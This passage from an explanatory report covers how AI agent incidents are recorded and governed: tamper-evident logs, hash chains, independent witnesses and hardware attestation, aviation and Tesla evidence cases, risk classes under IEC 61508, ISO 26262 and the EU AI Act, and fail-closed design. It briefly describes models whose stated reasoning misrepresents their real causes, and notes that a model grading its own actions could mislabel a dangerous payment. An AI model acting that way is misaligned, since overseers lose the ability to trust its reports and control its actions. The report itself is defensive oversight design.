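| Inputs | The invoice file and everything else the model received | Whether the wrong account number came from a document or from the model |
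| Versions | The exact model, its settings, the prompt and the harness code | Whether something changed shortly before the failure |
| Tool calls and replies | The order as the model wrote it, the order as the harness sent it, and the bank's reply | Where the number changed |
| Permissions | The payment limit in force at that moment | Whether the harness should have blocked the order |
| Approvals | Who approved the payment, and the text they saw | Whether they approved this payment or a different one |
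| Clock times | The harness's time, the bank's time and the gap between the two clocks | Which event came first |
| Stop trigger | The rule or person that stopped the agent | Whether the stop was a response to the wrong payment |
| Effects of the stop | Cancelled orders, ended processes, withdrawn permissions | Which changes came from the agent and which from the shutdown |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record with eight fields for every action. It separates the action the model proposed from the action that ran, and it names any other agent that delegated the task. None of the fields covers a stop, so a harness that uses this format should log the stop as a separate event.

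Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. In a test with planted failures, researchers looked for the record of the safety check on a harmful action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the proper field returned only the relevant one. The researchers wrote both the failures and the searches, so the benefit in a real investigation may be smaller.

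### Why a rerun doesn't reproduce the event

Running the model again with the same inputs and model version doesn't recreate the original event, as Sokolov (2026) explains in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so a faithful rerun also needs the exact state of the random number generator when the model began to write, and the same arithmetic in the same order.

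The order of addition matters because computers round. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. When two candidate words are almost tied, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may change too.

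Reruns are still useful as experiments. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes replaying a failed job many times with the recorded tool replies, so that no new payment goes out, and then doing the same with one element removed. Suppose the agent pays the stranger in 14 of 20 replays, but in only 2 of 20 when one email is removed. The email then raises the chance of the wrong payment from about 10% to 70%, which is good evidence that it contributed. But the replays only estimate how the model tends to behave and can't replace a record of what it did that night. The method also fails if the model's provider has changed the model without telling anyone.

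The model's written reasoning may not show why the agent chose that account, because the reasoning is also generated text. Sardianos and colleagues cite research in which the reasons that models gave did not match what had actually influenced their answers. Their design records an agent's explanation but never treats it as a cause. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave such reasoning out of the record entirely because it varies between models and may contain private or proprietary material, and because the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

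Omitting the system's reasoning from the record seems wasteful where the contract allows recording it. If the reasoning mentions a message about new bank details, an investigator knows to look for that message among the inputs. The message, and replays of the run without it, can then serve as the evidence.

### The flight-recorder pattern

A flight recorder runs continuously because nobody knows when a failure will begin. If storage is limited, it writes to a buffer that overwrites its oldest data until a trigger, such as an impact, freezes the buffer. Ideally, the recorder also has its own power supply so that the failure can't switch it off. Afterwards, somebody other than the operator takes charge of the recording.

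A warehouse cart whose camera produces 2 megabytes a second needs only 1.2 gigabytes to keep the last ten minutes. Recording has to continue after the trigger until the situation is stable. In the Cruise crash, a recorder that stopped at the moment of impact would have missed the car dragging the pedestrian.

For a software agent, the equivalent of separate power is a recorder that runs on another machine, where a memory leak in the harness can't crash it. Custody is harder to arrange. Sokolov compares an agent's own signed log to a logbook that the crew writes. The log may be accurate and carefully kept, but its credibility depends on the operator's software. People trust a flight recorder, by contrast, because its manufacturer sealed it and an independent investigator opens it.

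### Jeju Air: four minutes without recorders

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 hit birds while approaching Muan airport in South Korea. It landed on its belly, overran the runway and struck an embankment. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died. According to the Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025), the flight data and cockpit voice recorders both stopped at 08:58:50, 4 minutes and 7 seconds before the impact. The crew made their emergency call six seconds after the recorders stopped.

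Nobody has publicly explained why both recorders stopped at once. SBS, a South Korean broadcaster, obtained 181 pages of the board's interim findings in January 2026 and found no explanation in them. The left engine's generator powered the flight data recorder, and the right engine's generator powered the voice recorder. An aviation professor interviewed by SBS said either engine should have been able to power both.

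The aircraft had no backup power for its voice recorder, which Claims Journal (2025) attributes to a decision about cost. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first recommended independent power in the late 1990s and wanted older aircraft to have it too, but the Federal Aviation Administration considered refitting them too expensive. The resulting American rule covered new aircraft from April 2010, and this one was built in 2009. If a loss of power stopped the voice recorder, the usual ten-minute backup would have covered the whole gap.

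South Korea later planned to require such backups on every aircraft its airlines newly bring into service, but not on existing fleets. The Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Implementation of Auxiliary Power Units for Black Boxes* explains that flight data recorders don't need a backup because an aircraft without power generates no data to record. The accident casts doubt on this reasoning, because data survived in another device that was still working.

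That device was the engines' electronic control unit. Investigators initially suspected that both engines had shut down. The Dong-Ilbo's *“Bird” 외침뒤 ‘퍼벅’…“치명적 손상” 선포후 블랙박스 꺼져* (2026) reports that the control data showed the left engine stopping at 08:58:54, as the crew had commanded, and the right one running until the impact. Security camera footage and radio traffic with the tower helped investigators reconstruct the flight path. The cockpit conversation is still missing, and it might have shown why the crew chose to shut down the left engine.

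The timing also shows why a record should include a comparison of its clocks. By the times above, the recorders stopped four seconds before the left engine did, but The Spokesman-Review, describing an earlier interim report, put the engine shutdown five seconds before the recorders stopped. Part of the difference may be the delay between a pilot's command and the engine's response. Until investigators settle the order, it is hard to say whether the shutdown could have cut the recorders' power.

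Korean officials handled the recorders well but mishandled the wreckage. ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash* reports that they sent both recorders to the NTSB for closer examination. The Korean board packed the wreckage into large sacks and nets without properly checking it for human remains. SBS reported, citing a government inspection, that the board then left the wreckage under tarpaulins on an airport road for about 14 months, although the rules required protection from the weather. KBS World's *Investigators Blame Poor Leadership for Inadequate Recovery Efforts* reports that the inspectors requested reprimands for 12 people, including six investigation board officials. Even an independent custodian needs a storage plan and someone to check that the plan is followed.

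### Tesla: a recording that one side controlled

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a recording existed, and the parties disputed who had it. The case concerned an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that a Tesla Model S ran through a stop sign and hit a parked car at about 60 mph. The Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. The collision killed Naibel Benavides and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

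Electrek's (2025) account is hostile to Tesla but draws on the trial transcript. It reports that the car then packed its sensor video and other data into a single file, sent the file to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy, all within about three minutes. The police and the plaintiffs tried for years to obtain the data.

A hacker known as greentheonly eventually found the data on a forensic copy of the car's Autopilot computer, an exact duplicate of its storage. It took him minutes, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, and Tesla has since admitted in court that it still has a copy of the file. The Spokesman-Review quotes Tesla's lawyer, who said the company was "clumsy" in handling the data but denied doing anything improper. Tesla said it couldn't find the data.

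Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that the jury held Tesla liable for $42.5 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The jury was ruling on Tesla's responsibility for the crash, so the size of the award doesn't prove that the company hid the file on purpose.

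The crash triggered the recorder, which moved the data off the wrecked car to a safer place. But the car deleted its local copy, leaving the only readily usable one with a company that had an interest in the outcome. Keeping the local copy until an outside party released it would have avoided much of the dispute. An automatic receipt sent to the car's owner, with the file's name, the time and a short fingerprint of its contents, would have done the same. It would have proved that the file existed and made any replacement detectable.

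### A hash chain with three entries

Such a fingerprint is called a hash. It is a number that a fixed calculation produces from a piece of data, designed so that nobody can find different data with the same number. In a hash chain, each log entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

*h*(*n*) = *H*(entry *n*, *h*(*n* − 1))

A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the payment in pounds and keep the last three digits, starting from a previous hash of 0:

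| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4,200 | 7 × 0 + 4,200 = 4,200 | 200 |
| 2 | £1,150 | 7 × 200 + 1,150 = 2,550 | 550 |
| 3 | £860 | 7 × 550 + 860 = 4,710 | 710 |

If somebody changes entry 2 to £1,650, its hash should be 050, which doesn't match the stored 550. If they also replace the stored hash, entry 3's hash should be 210, which doesn't match the stored 710. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash. Anyone who controls the whole log can do that, and the forged chain will then look valid unless someone else has kept the number 710.

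Deleting the end of the log is even easier. Without entry 3, the first two entries still fit together, and the log looks like a complete record of two payments. Again, only someone who holds the last hash can tell that an entry is missing.

Keeping copies of the hash doesn't help if an entry was false when it was written. If the agent paid £8,600 and the harness recorded £860, the hash chain will still verify with the wrong amount in it. A payment that was never logged also leaves no gap in the chain.

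The toy calculation is too weak for real use because a payment of £2,150 in entry 2 would also give 550. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has yet found two inputs with the same result.

### Publishing the last hash

Agent Flight Recorder deals with the missing ending by regularly publishing a hash where its operator can't change it. It groups entries into batches, normally of 100, hashes them in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The operator can then prove that an entry belongs to a batch by supplying about seven other hashes instead of all 100 entries. The recorder links each batch to the one before and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers hold jointly.

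Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A hash chain alone exposed the edits and deletions at nine positions but missed both at the last entry. It would presumably have caught changes to every other entry too, but the last entry records what the agent did just before the failure. With batches added, the recorder caught every edit and deletion. This assumes that an intruder can't also rewrite the stored batch data, and the researchers acknowledge that detecting a cut-off ending after a break-in requires a copy on another machine. Only publication exposed an operator who showed two versions of the log to different people.

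The overhead is small. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per entry and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. If the invoice job writes ten entries per invoice, the night's 5,000 entries would take a quarter of a second to record, fill 2.6 megabytes, and cost about 12 cents to publish on the cheap network.

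Entries in an unfinished batch are unprotected. At one entry per second, these entries could cover the last 100 seconds before the crash. The harness should close the current batch early when it seals its record during a shutdown, and a separate recorder should do the same if the harness suddenly stops communicating.

Outsiders can verify that published entries are unchanged, but they have to trust the operator to send every action through the recorder. They also depend on the operator to hand over the contents on request, because the blockchain holds only hashes. Many companies don't need a blockchain. If the company and its auditor already trust each other, the harness can email the latest hash to the auditor every few minutes.

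### Noticing missing entries

Sardianos and colleagues start from the premise that "the record is produced by the suspects". In HANSARD, separate programs called witnesses observe the agents at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task delegation. The agents can't control the witnesses, which keep their signing keys in protected hardware. Each witness numbers its entries, so if the log of orders to the bank contains entries 57, 58 and 60, somebody has removed entry 59.

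Numbering, like a hash chain, can't reveal that entries are missing from the end of the log until another entry arrives. HANSARD reduces this problem by continuously publishing hashes. But a payment sent by a route that no witness watches gets no number and so leaves no gap. Before the system starts, its operator must therefore publish a signed list of the routes the system records and those the operator knows it doesn't. A court can then tell whether a missing record never existed or has disappeared.

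The design also limits what an investigator may claim:

| Available evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A narrative based on the log | An idea worth investigating |
| A sealed log with no unexplained gaps, from one witness | A description of what the log recorded |
| The same, plus replays with elements removed | A claim about the cause |
| The same, confirmed by a witness in another organisation | A claim that a named person or company was responsible |

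Causes are especially hard to establish when agents are interchangeable. Suppose any of three identical agents would have made the wrong payment. Removing one changes nothing, because another steps in, so no single agent seems to have caused the harm. HANSARD measures this with a number it calls the synergy residual. If *v* is the fall in the probability of harm after a removal, then

*ρ* = (*v*(all agents) − sum of *v*(each agent alone)) / *v*(all agents)

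For the three agents, *ρ* = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, so the harm came from the group. If two agents work in sequence and removing either would have prevented the payment, *ρ* = (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. A company that runs spare agents for reliability could also score close to 1, so a high value isn't a sign of bad intent.

Sardianos and colleagues have designed HANSARD but not built it, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the overhead of recording at all five points is acceptable in a busy system. The design also depends on the protected hardware and on witnesses in different organisations not colluding. The numbering and the published list of routes seem worth adopting on their own, since an ordinary harness can add both.

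### Checking which model was running

A complete, unaltered log can still be wrong about which system produced it. If somebody replaced the audited model that reads the invoices with a cheaper one, the harness might keep signing entries that name the audited model. Sokolov proposes linking each entry to a measurement by a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. The chip collects hashes of the software the computer loads as it starts. It can later sign those hashes together with a hash of the agent's action and a fresh random number from whoever is checking.

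The checker compares the signed hashes with those of the approved software. In Sokolov's experiment, it accepted the approved configuration and rejected a changed model measurement, a replayed old signature, and a forged outcome attached to a valid signature.

The experiment used a software imitation of the chip and a made-up number in place of a real model's measurement, so it shows that the steps work together but not how secure they are on real hardware. Sokolov gives no costs, and the method still requires trust, now in the chip's manufacturer and an independent checker. It also can't show that anyone had authorised a payment, so it only supplements the log.

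### Privacy and retention

An incident record of the invoice job contains bank details, emails and the names of staff who approved payments. An auditor investigating three payments doesn't need to see the other 497. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each entry with a separate key, so the operator can release three keys and keep the rest. The hashes still let the auditor confirm that those three entries belong to the original log. This works as long as the operator decides what to release, but a court that obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it.

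Destroying keys can also delete data without breaking the chain, since the contents become unreadable but the hashes remain. But destroying only an entry's key doesn't make the entry unreadable, because the system can recalculate that key from the batch key. The batch key seems to have the same problem, since it comes from a master key. Tool names and times also stay readable. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this method satisfies European privacy law.

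Short retention protects privacy, but investigations can start late. The EU's AI Act requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, which Sardianos and colleagues consider short compared with how long intruders can stay hidden or a lawsuit can last. The Benavides trial began more than six years after the crash. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping the hashes for years, since they are small and reveal little, and the contents for less time. The hashes could later prove that a record had existed, but couldn't restore its contents. The harness therefore also needs a way to suspend automatic deletion as soon as anyone reports an incident, or the contents may be deleted before people agree on who should investigate.

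### Repairing the system without destroying the evidence

After a failure, the company wants its agent running again quickly, but an investigator wants the system left untouched. A restart erases the computer's memory, which may hold the only evidence of a memory leak's cause. But suppliers may go unpaid while the system is left as it is.

Staff can usually preserve the evidence and still restart the job if they make a copy first. They cut off the agent's access to the bank, pause the machine and copy its disk and memory. They then hash the copy, give the hash to somebody outside the team, and restart the job on a different machine. Copying 8 gigabytes of memory at 200 megabytes a second takes 40 seconds, and a large disk might take an hour. If they must reuse the original machine, they should at least wait for the copy to finish.

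Switching on a recovered device can destroy evidence. PC Gamer reports that Tesla's Autopilot computers normally uploaded their crash data and then marked the copy in the car for deletion, so powering up the recovered unit near an internet connection could have put the data at risk. greentheonly worked on the forensic copy instead.

A physical scene is harder to preserve. If someone is trapped under a vehicle, rescuers have to move it, and investigators will have to rely on recordings and photographs. The company can decide when to release the original machine after a duplicate payment, but an outside investigator should decide after a death or serious injury. In either case, whoever makes the repairs should record each change and its time, so that an investigator doesn't mistake their work for the agent's.

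## What do risk classes require of a failing system?

Engineers and lawmakers use risk classes to grade a system, or one of its functions, by the harm its failure could do, because a duplicate payment and a fatal crash call for different precautions. The class determines how reliable the safeguards must be and, under some laws, which records the owner must keep. The older engineering standards grade single functions, while the EU's AI Act mostly grades a system by its purpose. An agent that can read a file and then move money fits neither approach well.

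### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function is one specific protection, such as a valve that closes when a tank is nearly full. If the function has to act no more than once a year, IEC 61508 calls it a low-demand function and limits its average probability of failing when needed:

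| Level | Probability of failure on demand | In other words, it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Between 1 time in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | Between 1 time in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Between 1 time in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Between 1 time in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

To find the level, an engineer compares how often the danger arises with how often people will accept the harm:

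*p*(failure on demand) ≤ tolerable frequency of harm / frequency of demand

Suppose the tank's normal control sticks once in ten years, and the owner will accept one overflow in 5,000 years. The valve's probability of failure must then be at most (1/5,000) / (1/10) = 0.002, which requires SIL 2. If a separate alarm lets an operator prevent nine out of ten overflows, the limit rises to 0.02 and SIL 1 is enough. But if the alarm and the valve share a level sensor, one fault can disable both, and the engineer can't count on the alarm.

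The level also determines how engineers develop the function. A valve wears out at a rate they can estimate, and frequent testing lowers the chance that it is already broken when needed. Programming mistakes have no such rate, so IEC 61508 requires stricter methods for specifying, writing and checking software at higher levels. Neither approach suits a language model, because nobody can fully specify its behaviour or review it line by line. It therefore makes sense to put the safety function in ordinary code outside the model, as in the Simplex architecture. In principle, a payment gateway that rejects orders above a limit could meet the requirements of a level even if the model behind it couldn't.

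That gateway checks 500 orders a night, so it would not be a low-demand function. For functions that act more than once a year, IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour instead, with a range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1 and 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4.

### One steering function, with and without a driver

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, derives the class from three ratings of what could happen if a function fails:

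| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | Light or moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | – |
| Exposure (E) | Very rare situation | Under 1% of driving time | 1% to 10% | Over 10% |
| Controllability (C) | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm | At least 90% can | Fewer than 90% can | – |

The standard's lookup table gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety integrity level. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Adding makes sense because each step in exposure or controllability represents a roughly tenfold change, so adding steps resembles multiplying probabilities.

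A fault in a car's lane-keeping function could make the car pull towards the next lane on a motorway. The collision could kill, so severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their time on motorways, so exposure is E4. If the driver has both hands on the wheel, and the designers have made the steering motor weak enough for almost anyone to overpower, controllability is C1 and the total of 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 gives ASIL B.

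If the same car has no driver, nobody can hold the wheel straight. Controllability becomes C3, which raises the total to 10, and the function needs ASIL D. This is two levels higher than with a driver, even though the motor, the fault and the road are the same.

The target rate for dangerous random hardware failures is under 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and under 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 5,000 hours a year, those limits correspond to one such failure every 20 years for ASIL D and one every two years for ASIL B.

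These ratings leave out several failures discussed earlier. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but investigators found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but still misjudge their surroundings. Each rating also applies to a single vehicle, so the possibility that a hundred cars stop together doesn't raise the class. Because only injuries count, the invoice agent would get no level, however much money it could lose.

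### The scale that IEEE 7009 dropped

The IEEE project for a fail-safe design standard originally planned to grade systems directly on their ability to fail safely. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry for the project, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, describes a scope that includes methods for testing and certifying this ability, with grades "from weak to strong", and instructions for improving systems that do badly.

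The scope that IEEE (2024) published with the finished standard, IEEE 7009-2024, omits that part but keeps the rest, a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms in a robust, transparent and accountable way. Ken Wallace, who chairs IEEE's working group, calls the standard a "requirement-based framework", which suggests that a design either meets a requirement or doesn't. The 45-page standard may still contain a scale, but a company that advertises a "strong" rating under IEEE 7009 should have to name the clause it relies on.

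There is also a good reason not to use a single scale. A system is fail-safe only for particular combinations of faults, so an average grade would hide the combination that matters.

### What the EU AI Act requires

A system can count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists uses in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that only specified uses count, not every AI system in those areas. The second is through Annex I, which lists product safety laws. If those laws require an outside body to assess a product, an AI system is high-risk when it is that product or a safety component of it.

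The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, clarified what a safety component is. AI qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it serves only convenience or efficiency. As in ISO 26262, the class depends on what happens when the system fails.

The duties most relevant to a failing system are these. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it:

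| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically log events throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks |
| 14 | Provider | Let the people overseeing it interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state |
| 15 | Provider | Make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults |
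| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months; suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if the system may present a risk |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for the cause |

The wording leaves designers a lot of freedom. Article 14 requires a safe state but doesn't define one, so the designer of a self-driving car, for example, has to decide whether stopping in the fast lane counts or the car must reach the hard shoulder. Under Article 15, redundancy "may include" backup and fail-safe plans but doesn't have to. Article 12 doesn't require tamper-evident logs. Articles 19 and 26 cover only the logs that the provider and the deployer each control, so the provider might hold the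 record of which model version ran while the deployer holds the tool calls. An investigator would need both records and a way to match them.

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the amended text of the incident rule, counts its deadlines from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The general limit is 15 days, but it is 10 days after a death and two days after a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete if a complete one follows, so a provider need not wait until it understands the cause. For a silent failure, the deadline doesn't start running until someone notices it. If that takes 60 days, as it did for the longest in Wu's study, a report on day 75 could still be on time.

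The provider must then investigate, and under the article the investigation includes corrective action. The ban on altering the system without telling the authorities therefore probably covers a quick patch or rollback as well as a laboratory test. The provider does not need the authorities' permission, so it can still make a forensic copy, notify them and restart the service the same day.

### Which duties apply when

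The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. Two dates now apply:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

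Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The postponement covers Articles 12, 14, 15, 19 and 26 but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. However, the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are also postponed, so probably no provider has to report under it before December 2027.

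The full high-risk rules don't apply directly to machines such as the warehouse cart, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of Annex I (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Articles 12, 14, 15, 19 and 73, but the list omits Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties. Cars are in the same part of Annex I, and their rules on automated driving largely come from the United Nations.

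### UN rules on fallback and recording

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and allow the driver to look away. When such a system reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and slows down, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². A recorder stores the time of each takeover request and each manoeuvre.

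A broader regulation for automated driving is close to becoming law. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum approved it on 24 June 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of draft Regulation No. 185, which will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the regulation will bind countries that apply it, as the EU and Japan are expected to, while a parallel text for countries such as the United States and China is only a template.

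Both new texts have a rule for drivers who don't respond. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a software vendor's summary of the template, separates features that need a person ready to take over from those that don't. If that person is missing or doesn't react, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". This new name for the minimal risk condition fits Koopman's point that the stop has to reduce the risk, not minimise it.

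The new name doesn't specify where the car should stop. SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), proposed in April, two months before the text was final, deals with the duty to report cars that fail to reach this condition. It notes that this duty doesn't cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, because the regulation doesn't define one. On that reading, the cars that stopped in live lanes in Wuhan might not have counted as failures to reach a safe stop, although other reporting duties might have applied.

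The drafts also specify what the car must record. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists an agreed amendment that requires images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. In the Cruise crash, a recording triggered by the impact would have shown most of the dragging but missed the last 1.8 seconds before the final stop, unless a later event had triggered another recording.

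Regulation No. 157 prescribes particular manoeuvres, while the new texts leave more to the manufacturer. In a meeting record included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the new texts rely less on pass/fail tests than on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars on the road, and according to UN News (2026), their safety management will be audited. Relying on a safety case lets a manufacturer choose different fallbacks for a collision and a lost network link, which a fixed rule might not allow. But the safety case will cover a shared failure like the one in Wuhan only if somebody anticipates it.

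### Why one class doesn't fit an agent

The AI Act's classes depend on what a system is for, and a general-purpose agent can be used for almost anything. Annex III doesn't mention paying suppliers, so the high-risk duties don't apply to the invoice agent, although it could empty the company's account. If the company used the same model and harness to rank job applicants, the system would be high-risk. Because the company had changed the system's purpose, it would also take on the provider's duties. The original provider normally has to help with documentation and technical access, but under the Digital Omnibus it can avoid this by stating clearly that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

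The Act covers some agents through the models they use. According to a draft guideline from the European Commission (2025), providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents. But the provider may never see what the invoice agent did.

A single class for the whole agent would be too coarse even if the law provided one. Suppose the agent makes 500 payments and eight harmless reads for each payment. If its class required a person to approve every call, that person would have to approve 4,500 calls, which would take 25 hours at 20 seconds each. If a lower class required no approvals, a £50,000 payment to an unknown account could go through without approval, just as a file read would.

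### Grading each action

The alternative is to grade each action before it runs. This is closer to the older standards, which have always graded braking or steering separately from the radio. An agent's grade for an action should depend mainly on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how many people or systems it would affect. The last criterion is listed separately because the car standard's ratings leave it out.

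Three classes are enough for the invoice job. An action belongs in class 1 if it affects nothing outside the system and a restore would undo it completely. It belongs in class 3 if a mistake would be serious and either hard to reverse or widespread. All other actions belong in class 2.

| Action | Severity of a mistake | Can anyone reverse it? | Reach | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Slight | Nothing to reverse | One file | 1 |
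| Pay £400 to a known supplier | Slight | Probably, with a refund | One supplier | 2 |
| Pay £50,000 to a new account | Serious | Perhaps not | One payee | 3 |
| Change every supplier's account number | Serious | The register, but not payments already made from it | All suppliers | 3 |

If 15 of the night's payments are in class 3, approving them takes five minutes instead of 25 hours. The other duties can rise with the class as well. The following table is an illustration, not a requirement of any law or standard:

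| Duty | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The harness pauses and may restart by itself | The gateway blocks further orders until one person releases it | The gateway holds each action for approval; after a stop, two people must release it |
| State | Regular checkpoints | A ledger entry before and after the action | The same, plus a fresh check of permissions and account details, and a prepared compensation |
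| Evidence | An ordinary log, kept for a month | Inputs, tool call and reply, kept for six months | The same, plus the approval and the text the approver saw, kept for years, with a hash held outside the company |

The harness has to assign the class with ordinary code that checks the tool, the amount and the recipient. If the model classified its own actions, a mistake or manipulation could lead it to label a dangerous payment as harmless. For some tools, these details don't show how risky a call is. A tool that runs any command could list a folder or delete a database, so its calls belong in class 3 unless a sandbox limits what they can affect.

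Grading actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. If payments below £5,000 are in class 2, an agent could make 20 payments of £4,900 and move £98,000 without approval. The harness should grade the running total as well as each payment. Reading a confidential file is harmless until the agent sends an email, so the email's grade should depend on what the agent has already read.

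The main objection to such classes is that they rest on judgement. A loss of £5,000 is trivial for one company and ruinous for another. Whether a payment can be reversed depends on the recipient's honesty. Two careful people could put the same email in different classes, and a manager who wants fewer interruptions has a reason to choose the lower one.

The same is true of the established standards. In the steering example, two analysts might disagree about whether 99% of drivers could overpower the motor or only 90%, and that difference alone would move the function from ASIL B to ASIL C. But the car industry has decades of crash data and published examples to argue from, and there is no equivalent for agents.

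A company can make its judgements easier to check by writing down examples for each class and having two people grade new tools separately. When they disagree, the higher class is the safer choice unless it leaves staff approving hundreds of harmless actions a night. Staff will then probably stop reading the requests and approve the £50,000 payment as quickly as the rest.

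## Should a system block or allow when its own safeguard breaks?

The code that grades the invoice agent's payments can fail like any other program. It might crash, time out or lose the file that contains its rules. The harness then has a payment order and no verdict on it. If it blocks the order, it fails closed, and if it sends the order unchecked, it fails open. (Circuit breakers use the words the other way round, since an open breaker blocks calls.)

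### A locked door in a fire

An electric door lock poses the same problem in a power cut. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) says the door trade calls a lock "fail safe" if it unlocks without power and "fail secure" if it stays locked. A storeroom lock that stays locked keeps thieves out, but if it also controls the way out, people inside can be trapped if a fire cuts the power.

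In the lock trade, "fail safe" means fail-open, but an unlocked door isn't always the safe one. The US National Institutes of Health's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) requires fail-secure locks on areas such as biocontainment laboratories, as long as people can still get out.

Most doors meet both demands because the lock controls only the outside handle. In a power cut, nobody can enter without a key, but anyone inside can leave. OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, a US workplace safety rule, bans any device on an exit door that could restrict emergency use of the exit if the device fails. An electromagnetic lock can also stop people from leaving, so it has to release when the power fails.

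Designers can often divide an agent's actions in the same way. If the payment check breaks, the harness can block new payments while still letting staff cancel old ones.

### Weighing the loss against the delay

For a single action, the choice comes down to a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the chance that an unchecked action is harmful, *L* the loss it would then cause, and *C* the cost of blocking it. The harness should block when

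*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that a delay costs $5 of somebody's time:

| | Production | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a harmful action | $50,000 | $100 |
| Expected loss if unchecked | 0.1% × $50,000 = $50 | 0.1% × $100 = $0.10 |
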